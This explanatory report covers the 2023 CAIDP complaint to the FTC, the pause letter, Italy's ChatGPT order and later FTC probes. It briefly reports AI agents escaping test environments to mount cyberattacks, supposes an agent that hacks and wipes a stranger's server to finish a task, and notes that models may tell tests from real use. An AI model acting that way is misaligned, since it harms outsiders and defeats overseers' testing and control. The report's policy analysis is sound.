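# Calls to investigate and pause GPT releases, and the argument that AGI distracts from present harms

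## Background: GPT models, AGI and two kinds of worry about them

Since March 2023, campaigners, researchers and public officials have asked regulators to investigate OpenAI (the American company that makes ChatGPT) and its rivals, and to stop new releases until safeguards exist. A parallel dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most human work. Some critics argue that attention to AGI distracts regulators from harms AI already causes, and that even hostile discussion of AGI makes it seem more credible. Both disputes are about large language models, which OpenAI sells under the name GPT.

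### How a GPT model works and how it reaches people

A language model is a program that predicts text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines the term by that task, which is to estimate how likely each token is to come next, given some context. Tokens are usually words or fragments of words. To write a paragraph, the program picks a likely token, appends it, and predicts again from the longer text. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and a transformer is a type of neural network. During training, computers run the network over an enormous body of text and keep adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it predicts the next token better.

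Models trained to predict text turned out to gain other abilities too. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of web text solely to predict the next word. Web pages contain plenty of examples of people summarising, translating and answering questions, so GPT-2 could also do these things, though well below the level of specialised systems. OpenAI expected more data and computing power to help. GPT-3, released the following year, had 175 billion parameters. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned survey of the evidence, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that leading systems achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. "GPT-class model" is a convenient name for OpenAI's series and its rivals' equivalents, and a "frontier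 model" is one of the most capable at a given time.

Release, also called deployment, means making a trained model available to customers or the public. It can happen months after training ends. In between, the developer refines the model for particular uses and tests it for dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models at this stage because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

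Halting the training of models and halting their release have different effects. A halt to training prevents developers from building stronger models but leaves current products alone. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, called for this in 2023, and its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) exempt systems already on the market. If only release is halted, customers don't get the product, but the developer can go on training and use the result in-house. A release is also harder to reverse if the company has published the model's parameters, because anyone with a copy can keep running it. A company that sells access from its own servers can switch that access off.

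Selling access also puts one model inside many products. CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), a complaint by the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, describes the arrangement in its first weeks. Customers could use one version of GPT-4 for six cents per thousand input tokens and twelve cents per thousand output tokens. OpenAI was adding plugins, initially eleven, that connected the model to travel, finance and shopping services. Meyer's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (2023) noted that Microsoft's search engine Bing already had a chat feature that ran on OpenAI's technology. A person may use the model through another firm's app and never see the name GPT. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. A flaw in a widely used model can appear in all the services built on it at once, and an order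 against one release can affect all of them too. This is a large part of why campaigners target releases.

### A company with AGI as its mission

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is economic and does not require consciousness or any likeness to a human mind. The charter gives no test for deciding when machines outperform humans at "most" such work. Looser definitions circulated from the start. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described the aim as making machines "smarter than people", a vaguer standard that a system could arguably meet without meeting the charter's, or the reverse.

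OpenAI's charter warns that the late stages of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. It also argues that OpenAI must stay at the cutting edge to have any influence on how AGI is developed, which takes a great deal of money. *The OpenAI Mission*, by Brockman and Sutskever, explains that the company created a new legal entity, OpenAI LP, to raise more capital for building AGI. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in 2019, and OpenAI later released paid products.

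OpenAI faces two kinds of objection. The first is one that any company's customers might raise, such as a complaint about leaked data, and consumer and privacy law exist to deal with it. The second comes from people who take OpenAI's charter at its word. They have reason to worry about each new model, however well the company treats its customers, because OpenAI presents its models as steps towards AGI. These critics can quote the company itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has described the worst case for AI as "lights-out for all of us", a phrase Meyer repeated. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* acknowledged that outside review before training might become important "at some point". The Future of Life Institute quoted that sentence in its 2023 letter and replied that the point had come.

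OpenAI still addresses both kinds of worry. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised to prevent catastrophic harm and minimise "local harms", and that June OpenAI (2026) included both youth safety and frontier-model safety in a policy agenda. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said in the same passage that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

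### Present harms and existential risk

Present harms are injuries that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, privacy breaches, fabricated statements, surveillance and harm to vulnerable users. Chiara (2025) recounts a March 2023 bug, which OpenAI confirmed, that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The breach also affected subscribers' payment information, according to the Italian data protection authority's statement in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023). Bender and colleagues give an older example, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them" in Hebrew. That software was not a GPT model, but GPT models can also make errors that read fluently, so a reader who cannot check the output has no sign that it is wrong.

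Existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. One feared cause is biological, and Altman himself warns of "extremely capable models that make it easier to create a new pathogen". Humanity would survive most such outbreaks, so only those from which it could not recover count as existential. The other feared cause is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody can correct them or shut them down. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asks whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

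Claims about present harms and claims about extinction rest on different kinds of evidence. A data leak has a date, victims and a company that can confirm it. There can be no such record of extinction, so people have to argue from capability tests, smaller failures and forecasts. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Evidence on present harms is also patchy. Bengio and colleagues consider it well documented that AI is used for scams, fraud and non-consensual intimate imagery, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

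People also draw the line between the two kinds of worry in different places. Bengio and colleagues focused their 2026 edition on "emerging risks", in which they include scams as well as biological weapons and loss of control. They left bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all covered in the 2025 edition, to other assessments, including that of a United Nations panel.

Some cases would raise both kinds of worry. Suppose a firm tells an AI agent, meaning a model that can take actions on a computer, to probe the firm's own network for weaknesses, and the agent breaks into a stranger's server and wipes some records because doing so helps it finish. The stranger has lost data and may well have a claim, so this is a present harm. But it happened because the agent pursued its task beyond what its operators had authorised, which is what people mean by loss of control, though on a scale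 where the damage can still be repaired. A regulator looking for negligence and a researcher looking for early signs of something worse would both want to read the agent's logs and find out why tests before release had missed the behaviour. One possible reason is that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, a trend that Bengio and colleagues say could let dangerous capabilities go undetected.

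### Two early warnings

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld its finished GPT-2 model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse and spam. It released a much smaller version instead, 8 per cent of the full size according to MIT Technology Review. A version about a quarter of the full size followed in May, and one about half the size by August. OpenAI called this a staged release, meant to give people time to assess each model and its effects before the next one came out. Selected research institutions studied the larger versions in the meantime. In its August follow-up on GPT-2, OpenAI still thought it plausible that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the half-size model, would change its plan to publish the rest.

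Neither happened to a degree that stopped OpenAI from releasing the full model in November 2019. OpenAI's *GPT-2* release note reported that people surveyed by researchers at Cornell University gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version, so the last increase in size added little. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company judged too low for the detector to be used alone. The company said it had seen "no strong evidence" of actual misuse.

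That last finding is weaker than it looks, because the public had only had the smaller versions until then. It could mean that the model was harmless or that the delay did some good. Altman now calls the GPT-2 worry "misplaced", but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive models and learning from their use. Even in 2019, some outsiders thought the publicity was excessive. MIT Technology Review interviewed several doubters, including the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, while OpenAI's Jack Clark tied the exercise to preparing for AGI. OpenAI decided when to hold back, what would count as trouble and when to stop waiting, without any regulator taking part.

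OpenAI had worried about malicious users, but in 2021 Bender and colleagues worried about large models' ordinary behaviour, much of which they traced to the training text. For GPT-2, OpenAI had collected web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links with at least three points from users as a rough filter for quality. Bender and colleagues pointed out that this filter reflected the taste of Reddit's users. In a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of American users were men, and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. OpenAI then filtered GPT-3's data partly by its resemblance to GPT-2's. Bender and colleagues argued that the resulting model absorbs the outlook of people already over-represented online, including their stereotypes, and passes it on to everyone who reads its output.

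They also coined the term "documentation debt" for when a developer's dataset is undocumented and too big to document afterwards. Without a record of the data, nobody can trace a harmful output to its source or hold anyone accountable for it. They recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as the budget covers. Staged release doesn't address this problem, because the model has already been trained on the undocumented data before the first customer uses it.

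The phrase "stochastic parrots" in the paper's title expresses a further claim, that a language model stitches together sequences of words "without any reference to meaning". This claim has aged worse than the argument about data, because it is hard to reconcile with models doing mathematics at gold-medal level. The argument about data does not depend on it, since a system that understood everything it read could still pick up the prejudices in the text.

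Groups with quite different fears later used the paper. The Future of Life Institute cited it in the first note of its letter, alongside Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and CAIDP quoted the passage on documentation debt in its complaint.

### March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, and three organisations responded within about two weeks. In a letter dated 22 March and published on the 29th, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 March CAIDP asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of GPT-4. The same day, Italy's data protection authority ordered a temporary limit on ChatGPT's processing of personal data (decision summarised in Liguori and Foco, 2023).

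Objections to the letter came just as fast. Meyer reported that some people who agreed on the need for quick government regulation complained that the letter focused on machines that might one day exceed human intelligence and gave less space to misinformation, bias and other problems with systems already in use. Since that fortnight, it has remained unclear whether regulators can stop a release and whether talk of AGI keeps them from trying.

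## The 2023 complaint asking the US Federal Trade Commission to halt GPT releases

In an open letter of 20 March 2023, Marc Rotenberg and Merve Hickok, who led the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), promised to ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to "hit the pause button" while institutions and laws caught up, according to *In the Matter of OPEN AI (Federal Trade Commission 2023)* (2023), CAIDP's running record of the case. On 30 March they sent the FTC a 46-page complaint about OpenAI and GPT-4. Such a complaint asks the agency to act but is not a lawsuit. The people who file one need not have been harmed themselves, and the FTC is free to ignore it.

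### What CAIDP alleged and what it asked for

CAIDP set out its allegations under eight headings: bias, children's safety, consumer protection, cybersecurity, deception, privacy, transparency and public safety. The evidence is very uneven. CAIDP wrote about two pages under privacy on European data protection law, which the FTC does not enforce, before it mentioned an actual event, the chat-history bug in ChatGPT earlier in March. It cited the security firm Check Point under cybersecurity, which had already found criminals using OpenAI's products to build malicious tools. The consumer protection section consists mostly of questions from BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, about things that had not happened yet, such as ChatGPT scoring people for credit or insurance.

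For children's safety, CAIDP borrowed its examples from Senator Michael Bennet, who had described tests of a chatbot called My AI. Researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl got advice on how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. My AI was another company's product, and CAIDP did not say which model it ran on. About GPT-4 itself, it could only object that OpenAI had published no details of any checks or protections for children. (The FTC came to that subject later, in a 2025 study of companion chatbots.)

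CAIDP also alleged a lack of transparency. OpenAI had told researchers what text it used to train GPT-3, but for GPT-4 it withheld the training data, the size of the model and the training methods. Kate Crawford, a researcher whom CAIDP quoted, objected that outsiders could not predict harms or develop remedies without that information. The secrecy also meant that CAIDP could not inspect the product itself and had to rely on what others had written. Its best source was OpenAI, but its footnotes also cite Wikipedia, Twitter posts and a *New York Post* story.

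CAIDP wanted the FTC to investigate, find that the release of GPT-4 broke the law, and halt further commercial deployment of GPT. OpenAI would have to follow the FTC's guidance on AI before any later deployment, and undergo independent assessments both before deployment and throughout the product's life. CAIDP also asked for a public system for reporting incidents with GPT-4, like the one the FTC runs for consumer fraud, and for new rules setting baseline standards for the generative AI industry.

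The complaint's central request is loosely worded. CAIDP asked the FTC to block "further commercial releases of GPT-4" on the first page, but "further commercial deployment of GPT" in the closing list of requests. An order using the first wording might have stopped only new versions, while one using the second could have stopped OpenAI from signing up new customers for the version already on sale. Neither would have stopped OpenAI from training models. In a press release the same day, CAIDP (2023) made OpenAI's compliance with the FTC's guidance the condition for ending the halt.

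### Section 5 of the FTC Act

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Unfairness and deception have separate tests, and a company's conduct can be unfair without being deceptive, or vice versa.

A practice is deceptive if it includes a statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something material, meaning something that matters to the consumer's decision. Courts also treat a product claim as deceptive if the company has no reasonable basis for it. A company that advertises an accuracy rate it has never measured is therefore being deceptive, even if the figure turns out to be right.

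To establish unfairness, the FTC has to show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. If any of these is missing, the practice is not legally unfair, however reckless it looks. The test does not depend on what the company told anyone.

Congress added that the FTC may consider "established public policies" alongside all other evidence when judging unfairness, but may not make them the primary basis for its finding. CAIDP put this limit in a footnote. In the body of the complaint, it wrote that the FTC "is expected to consider" such policies, which is much stronger than the statute's "may consider."

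Because of this rule, the complaint begins with several pages on international principles. CAIDP cited two sets and asserted that both were established public policies within the meaning of the Act. The first is the AI Principles, adopted in 2019 by the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. These call for AI systems to be robust, secure and safe throughout their life, and for their makers to be accountable. The United States and the G20 both endorsed them, so it is reasonable to call them American public policy, though they are rather general. The second is the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, a human-rights framework endorsed by more than 300 experts and 70 organisations.

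CAIDP's central demand was assessment before release. Only the Universal Guidelines contain a provision that nobody should deploy an AI system before an adequate evaluation of its purpose, benefits and risks. They also include a duty to shut a system down if humans can no longer control it. But CAIDP did not show that any government had adopted them, so they had a weaker claim to be public policy than the other text.

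CAIDP also relied on the FTC's own advice to businesses. In 2020 an FTC official had written that the use of AI should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound", and ten days before the complaint the agency had warned AI companies that telling customers about possible misuse was hardly enough. Rotenberg said in the press release that CAIDP was "specifically asking" the FTC to determine whether OpenAI had complied with this guidance. This was a shrewd way to embarrass the agency into acting, but the argument would have carried less weight in court. FTC guidance explains how the agency interprets the law, and a company does not break the law just by not following that guidance.

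### The System Card as an admission

A system card is a developer's report on the risks it found when testing a model and the safeguards it applied. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, and CAIDP draws most of its case from it. CAIDP nearly always names a danger, quotes OpenAI's description of it, and points out that OpenAI put the model on sale anyway, "with full knowledge of these risks".

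The complaint could quote OpenAI's own statements about GPT-4's risks. OpenAI had found that the model could reproduce "harmful stereotypical and demeaning associations for certain marginalized groups", that it could help draft phishing emails, and that its fluency might make false content more persuasive. OpenAI also listed weapons proliferation as a danger and discussed how more powerful models tend to develop abilities nobody intended, including long-term planning and "power-seeking". It described its safeguards as limited and brittle.

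Quoting OpenAI's own findings was effective because the company could hardly dispute them, and because the unfairness test covers practices that are *likely* to cause injury as well as those that already have. Still, the quotations prove less than CAIDP wanted. Some describe a model that OpenAI wasn't selling. For example, the sentence about GPT-4 giving more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities begins "Without safety mitigations". OpenAI's knowledge of the risks also makes it look worse, but the unfairness test doesn't depend on what a company knew, and that knowledge doesn't increase anyone's injury.

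The System Card weakens the deception charge, because OpenAI can say that it hid nothing when it had published a long list of its product's faults. CAIDP could fairly answer that ordinary users don't read technical documents, and that the FTC had just declared warnings insufficient. But CAIDP was also demanding more openness from AI companies, and it never addressed the obvious risk that companies will disclose less if a candid safety report becomes the main evidence against the company that published it.

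OpenAI had worried that releasing GPT-4 would intensify a race among developers and lower safety standards as they hurried, so it recruited expert forecasters to predict how different ways of launching the model would affect this. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration, as would a quieter publicity campaign than GPT-3's. The forecast strongly supports a campaign for delay, because OpenAI itself commissioned it and published it alongside the product, but it is weak evidence under Section 5. The forecasters were predicting the pace of competition between laboratories, which is not an injury to anyone who buys GPT-4, and the passage CAIDP quoted contains no estimate of the size of the effect.

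### One allegation put through the tests

CAIDP stated the unfairness test twice but never applied it part by part to any allegation. Its allegation that GPT-4 makes things up is a good one to analyze this way, because few people doubted that it did.

CAIDP itself wanted to treat these fabrications as deception, which stretches the word. The deception test concerns what a seller conveys to a buyer, and it is hard to call a chatbot's false date a claim by OpenAI about its product, especially as OpenAI warned on its website that ChatGPT sometimes writes plausible but incorrect answers. CAIDP gave one paragraph to a more conventional deception argument. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suspected that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on exam questions that were already in its training data. If so, the impressive scores OpenAI announced may have lacked a reasonable basis. The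 FTC routinely handles complaints of this kind, but the natural remedy is to correct the advertising, which would leave the model on sale.

The charge fits unfairness better. An unfairness claim must first establish substantial injury, and CAIDP's best evidence of this was OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 "maintains a tendency to make up facts", often more convincingly than earlier models. In a product used this widely, that tendency makes false answers practically certain, but it does not show that anyone lost money, health or reputation because of one, and CAIDP named no consumer who had. In June 2023, after the complaint was filed, a Georgia radio host sued OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had allegedly accused him of embezzling money, as The Regulatory Review recounted. His lawsuit alleged an injury to only one person. Small losses across millions of users might well add up to a substantial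 injury, but CAIDP did not estimate them.

The evidence that users could not have avoided the injury is decent but arguable. A user can check an answer, but OpenAI conceded in the System Card that people come to trust a model that is right about subjects they know, so they may check less just when its errors get harder to spot. The evidence is much stronger for the radio host. By his account he was a bystander, and no care on his part could have kept ChatGPT from writing about him. The remaining question is whether the law counts someone in his position as a consumer.

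CAIDP offered almost no argument about GPT-4's benefits. How they weigh against the harm depends on the alternative to releasing it. If the alternative is no GPT-4 at all, OpenAI can count the product's entire value to its customers against the harm. But if the same model could be released after an independent assessment, consumers would lose only a few months' use of it, which is a much smaller benefit to weigh. CAIDP's remedies imply this second comparison, but the complaint didn't argue for it, as it needed to.

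The chat-history bug would have been a much stronger ground for the complaint, because personal details had leaked, users could not have prevented it, and nobody benefits from a leak. But the sensible response is an order requiring better data security, and the bug gives no reason to keep the next model off the market. CAIDP's best evidence of injury supported narrow orders, while its case for a halt had to rely mostly on harms that might happen later.

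### Existential risk in a consumer complaint

CAIDP conceded that existential risk "falls outside the realm of the FTC's legal authority" but still discussed it. It quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who thought it "inevitable that we will lose control over our future" if developers keep building systems around fixed objectives. It also quoted the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, published the day before, and listed the first 25 signatories, including Rotenberg.

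These pages do not support the legal case, since a Section 5 case needs an injury to consumers that the FTC can prove. They seem to be there to add urgency. CAIDP also misdescribed the letter, calling it a request to suspend "further deployment" of models such as GPT-4 and saying that this was "precisely the focus" of its own complaint. The letter was about training, as the passage CAIDP quoted next makes plain.

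CAIDP also cited people with quite different priorities. It presented an earlier appeal to slow down, made by Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, as a forerunner of the letter. It also quoted Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, who warned that hype about AI could distract from the power of a handful of firms. People could sign the same request without agreeing on these priorities.

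### How the FTC could have stopped a release

OpenAI did not need the FTC's permission to sell GPT-4, because the agency has no power to license AI models before they go on sale. But it can investigate almost any business, and once it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken or is breaking the law, it can bring a case in its own administrative system or in court. The fastest way to block a release would have been to ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction, which stops the conduct while the main case proceeds. The FTC could also have blocked a release through a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts conditions.

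The FTC can also require a company to delete a model it already has, and CAIDP pointed to two settlements as precedents. In 2021 the developer of a photo app, which had allegedly deceived users about facial recognition, had to delete its models and algorithms as well as users' photos. In 2022 a company that had improperly collected children's data had to destroy both the data and any algorithms derived from it. Such an order against GPT-4 would be more drastic than a pause. But both cases concerned how the company had handled people's data, and the FTC would have had to show something similar about OpenAI's training text, not just raise concerns about what the model might do.

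A halt was therefore legally possible, but it required either a court order or OpenAI's agreement. A judge would probably have refused to order one on the evidence CAIDP had assembled by March 2023.

### The July 2023 demand

In May, CAIDP researcher Christabel Randolph told the commissioners at a public meeting that the group had not received even an acknowledgement of its complaint. The FTC had still not acknowledged it by 10 July, when CAIDP filed a supplement. The supplement listed investigations that regulators in Italy, Canada, Japan and elsewhere had begun, and it added new concerns such as risks to democracy.

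Three days later the *Washington Post* published a leaked copy of a civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. Such a demand works like a subpoena before any lawsuit, requiring the company to hand over documents and answer questions. It does not accuse the company of anything or restrict what it sells. According to the law firm Mintz (2023), the FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices relating to privacy or data security, or to risks of harm to consumers, including harm to their reputations.

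The FTC's demand to OpenAI ran to 20 pages and 49 multipart requests. It covered the data the company had used to train every large language model since mid-2020, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit was struck by how much of the demand concerned marketing. The FTC asked for OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about what its products could do, its disclosures about their limits, and any research into what consumers understood.

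The fullest account is *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. On privacy, the FTC asked whether OpenAI had scraped its data from websites and what it did to remove personal information. ArentFox Schiff thought the FTC might be relying on the theory that people who post details on a social network have not agreed to their use in training a model. If a court accepted that theory, the consequences for the whole industry would be serious. On security, the FTC asked how many people the chat-history bug had affected and requested details of any "prompt injection" attacks, in which someone tricks a model into ignoring its instructions. It also requested complaints that OpenAI's models had made false or disparaging statements about individuals, as in the radio host's case.

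The FTC also used the System Card. It asked OpenAI for complaints and reports about the "safety challenges" listed there, from hallucinations and bias to cyberattacks and the proliferation of weapons. This was a more careful use of the document than CAIDP's, because the FTC sought evidence of which possible harms had occurred, which the complaint lacked.

CAIDP announced that the FTC had opened the investigation it requested, and wrote that the FTC's demand "closely traces" its complaint. The two documents do overlap, but this doesn't establish that the complaint led to the demand. Both draw on the same System Card and the same well-publicised bug, and the FTC had been publishing warnings about AI since 2020. LexBlog noted that several private lawsuits against OpenAI had also begun in the preceding month. CAIDP's July supplement is an especially unlikely cause, since it would have been hard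 for the FTC to draft 49 detailed requests in three days. The March complaint may have helped, but only CAIDP has drawn the connection.

The demand soon met political resistance. In September 2023 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), wrote to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, that the agency was exceeding its authority. In the past, he argued, it had gone after the harm that people did with a product and left the product's design alone. Policing training data for bias or misinformation would, in his view, also mean policing speech that the Constitution protects. He compared it to regulating the design of mobile phones in order to enforce the register of people who do not want sales calls. (ChatGPT, he mentioned, had helped to draft the letter.)

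Cruz's objection about design applies directly to what CAIDP wanted, because an assessment before release is an assessment of design. He was less convincing on procedure. By his own account, the FTC needs reason to believe that a company *possesses evidence* of an unfair or deceptive practice before it can issue a demand. He then asked Khan to prove that the FTC already had evidence of a *violation* by OpenAI. That is closer to the standard for bringing a case, and requiring investigators to meet it first would leave them little to investigate.

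### No public result, and a second investigation

In November 2023 CAIDP filed a second supplement, 37 pages long, on foreign enforcement, new problems with ChatGPT and commitments that it accused OpenAI of breaking. Another advocacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), filed its own complaint, *In re OpenAI*, in October 2024. EPIC asked for an injunction and deletion as well as an investigation, and argued that OpenAI also violated Section 5 by giving other companies the means to violate it.

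As of December 2026, no FTC order has held back a GPT release, and there appears to be no public record of a lawsuit, settlement or closing letter from the 2023 investigation. The FTC normally keeps consumer protection investigations confidential, and many end without any action, as ArentFox Schiff pointed out at the time, so the agency may have dropped the matter long ago.

Meanwhile, the FTC became less receptive to arguments like CAIDP's. In July 2025 the White House told it to review past orders and seek to change or drop those that "unduly burden AI innovation". The first order it dropped, according to Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026), was a 2024 settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could draft product reviews. The FTC had alleged that the tool produced false and deceptive reviews. In December 2025 its two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, set the order aside,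 and the agency concluded that its own complaint had "failed to satisfy the legal requirements of the FTC Act", as quoted by Alston & Bird. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concluded that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair. CAIDP's complaint would do badly by that standard because it relied heavily on what GPT-4 might do.

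On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers over possible risks to consumers. The investigation had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that AI agents escaped their testing environments and carried out cyberattacks. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) added that OpenAI had delayed its newest model that week over safety concerns.

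These incidents give the FTC firmer evidence than a list of risks, because the agents got into computers belonging to real outsiders. But the agents broke out during tests, which CAIDP's proposed halt to commercial releases would not stop.

On 14 October the FTC sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, the news site Axios reported (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Each runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). A person familiar with the investigation told Axios that the FTC also planned to make senior AI executives testify about their products. OpenAI promised in a statement to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

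## Italy's order against ChatGPT and the court ruling that annulled the fine

On 30 March 2023, the day CAIDP complained to the FTC, Italy's data protection authority (Garante Privacy, or the Garante) ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. The Garante acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since 2018, and did not need a law specific to AI.

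### How a privacy regulator can stop a chatbot

The GDPR covers companies that process personal data, which means collecting, storing or using almost any information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis for each use. The regulation lists six, and three came up in OpenAI's case: the person's consent, a contract with that person, and "legitimate interest". A company that relies on legitimate interest can use data without asking, as long as people's rights and interests do not override its reasons. It also has to tell people how it uses their data and let them object.

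If a company breaks these rules, a national authority can temporarily or permanently limit its data processing under Article 58(2)(f). The authority does not need a judge's prior approval or proof of the substantial injury that the FTC must show in an unfairness case. ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so a complete ban on processing amounts to an order to switch the service off. The EU's AI Act was still a draft in March 2023.

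OpenAI had no office in the EU, but the GDPR also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people there. OpenAI later argued that it had released ChatGPT as a free "research preview", and that the GDPR began to apply only once Europeans had discovered the preview and used it as a service. Garante Privacy rejected this argument in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that eventually fined OpenAI. It said that offering a service depends on the company's actions, not on what users discover, and applied the GDPR from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. That seems right, since otherwise a company could put any product online and ignore the GDPR until the product became popular.

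### The breach and the emergency order

The case began with the chat-history bug of 20 March 2023. For nine hours, the bug also exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. It affected 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers active during that time, including up to 440 people in Italy. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day and emailed the users concerned on 24 March. It also notified the Irish data protection authority within the 72 hours that the GDPR allows, because it was about to set up a subsidiary in Ireland. OpenAI did not notify the Garante, which opened its investigation after reading about the bug in the press.

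The Garante's emergency order concerned faults that dated from ChatGPT's launch and had little to do with the breach. Liguori and Foco list four grounds: OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, it had no proper legal basis for using the data to train its models, ChatGPT gave out false information about people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from signing up. In the statement in Otto Schmidt, the Garante added that its own tests had confirmed the inaccuracies.

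Critics of the order noted that the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, had signed it alone under an emergency procedure, without explaining why it could not wait for the authority's four-member panel to meet. The panel ratified the order on 8 April, which fixed the formal defect but did not explain the urgency. The best defence of acting so quickly is that the faults were continuing in a service with 1.8 million monthly users in Italy.

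In the newspaper *Il Foglio*, Scudiero (2023) also objected, in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, that checking users' ages would take more AI and complicate the handling of their data. This was a good point, and the later age checks confirmed it. He also wrote that Stanzione had in effect granted the moratorium that Elon Musk and others had just requested. This is much less convincing, because the Future of Life Institute's letter called for developers everywhere to stop training stronger models, whereas the Garante had stopped one company from running an existing service in one country.

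Blocking Italian users did not stop everything the order covered. Read literally, the order applied to the data of everyone in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT. The block did not change OpenAI's models, which kept whatever they had learned about Italians from the web, and a user in France could still ask ChatGPT about any of them.

### Nine conditions for switching it back on

On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the Garante. It spoke to the panel by video two days later, and then asked it to lift the order. On 11 April the panel agreed to suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven of nine conditions. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists all nine. The panel could intervene again if OpenAI carried them out poorly. The table groups related conditions.

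| What the Garante required | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| A notice explaining how OpenAI trains on personal data, with a link that users see before they register | 30 April | Published a notice and put links on its home, login and registration pages |
| Tools for users and non-users to object to the use of their data | 30 April | Put forms online |
| A way to correct false personal data or, if that is technically impossible, erase it | 30 April | Took requests by email or form, and said it was still researching correction |
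| Consent or legitimate interest, not contract, as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| An age gate, based on the age a user enters | 30 April | Refused new users under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| A plan for real age verification | 31 May, to start by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company |
| An information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed in advance | 15 May | Bought newspaper space without agreeing the content |

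OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions. The Garante announced ChatGPT's return the same day, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026).

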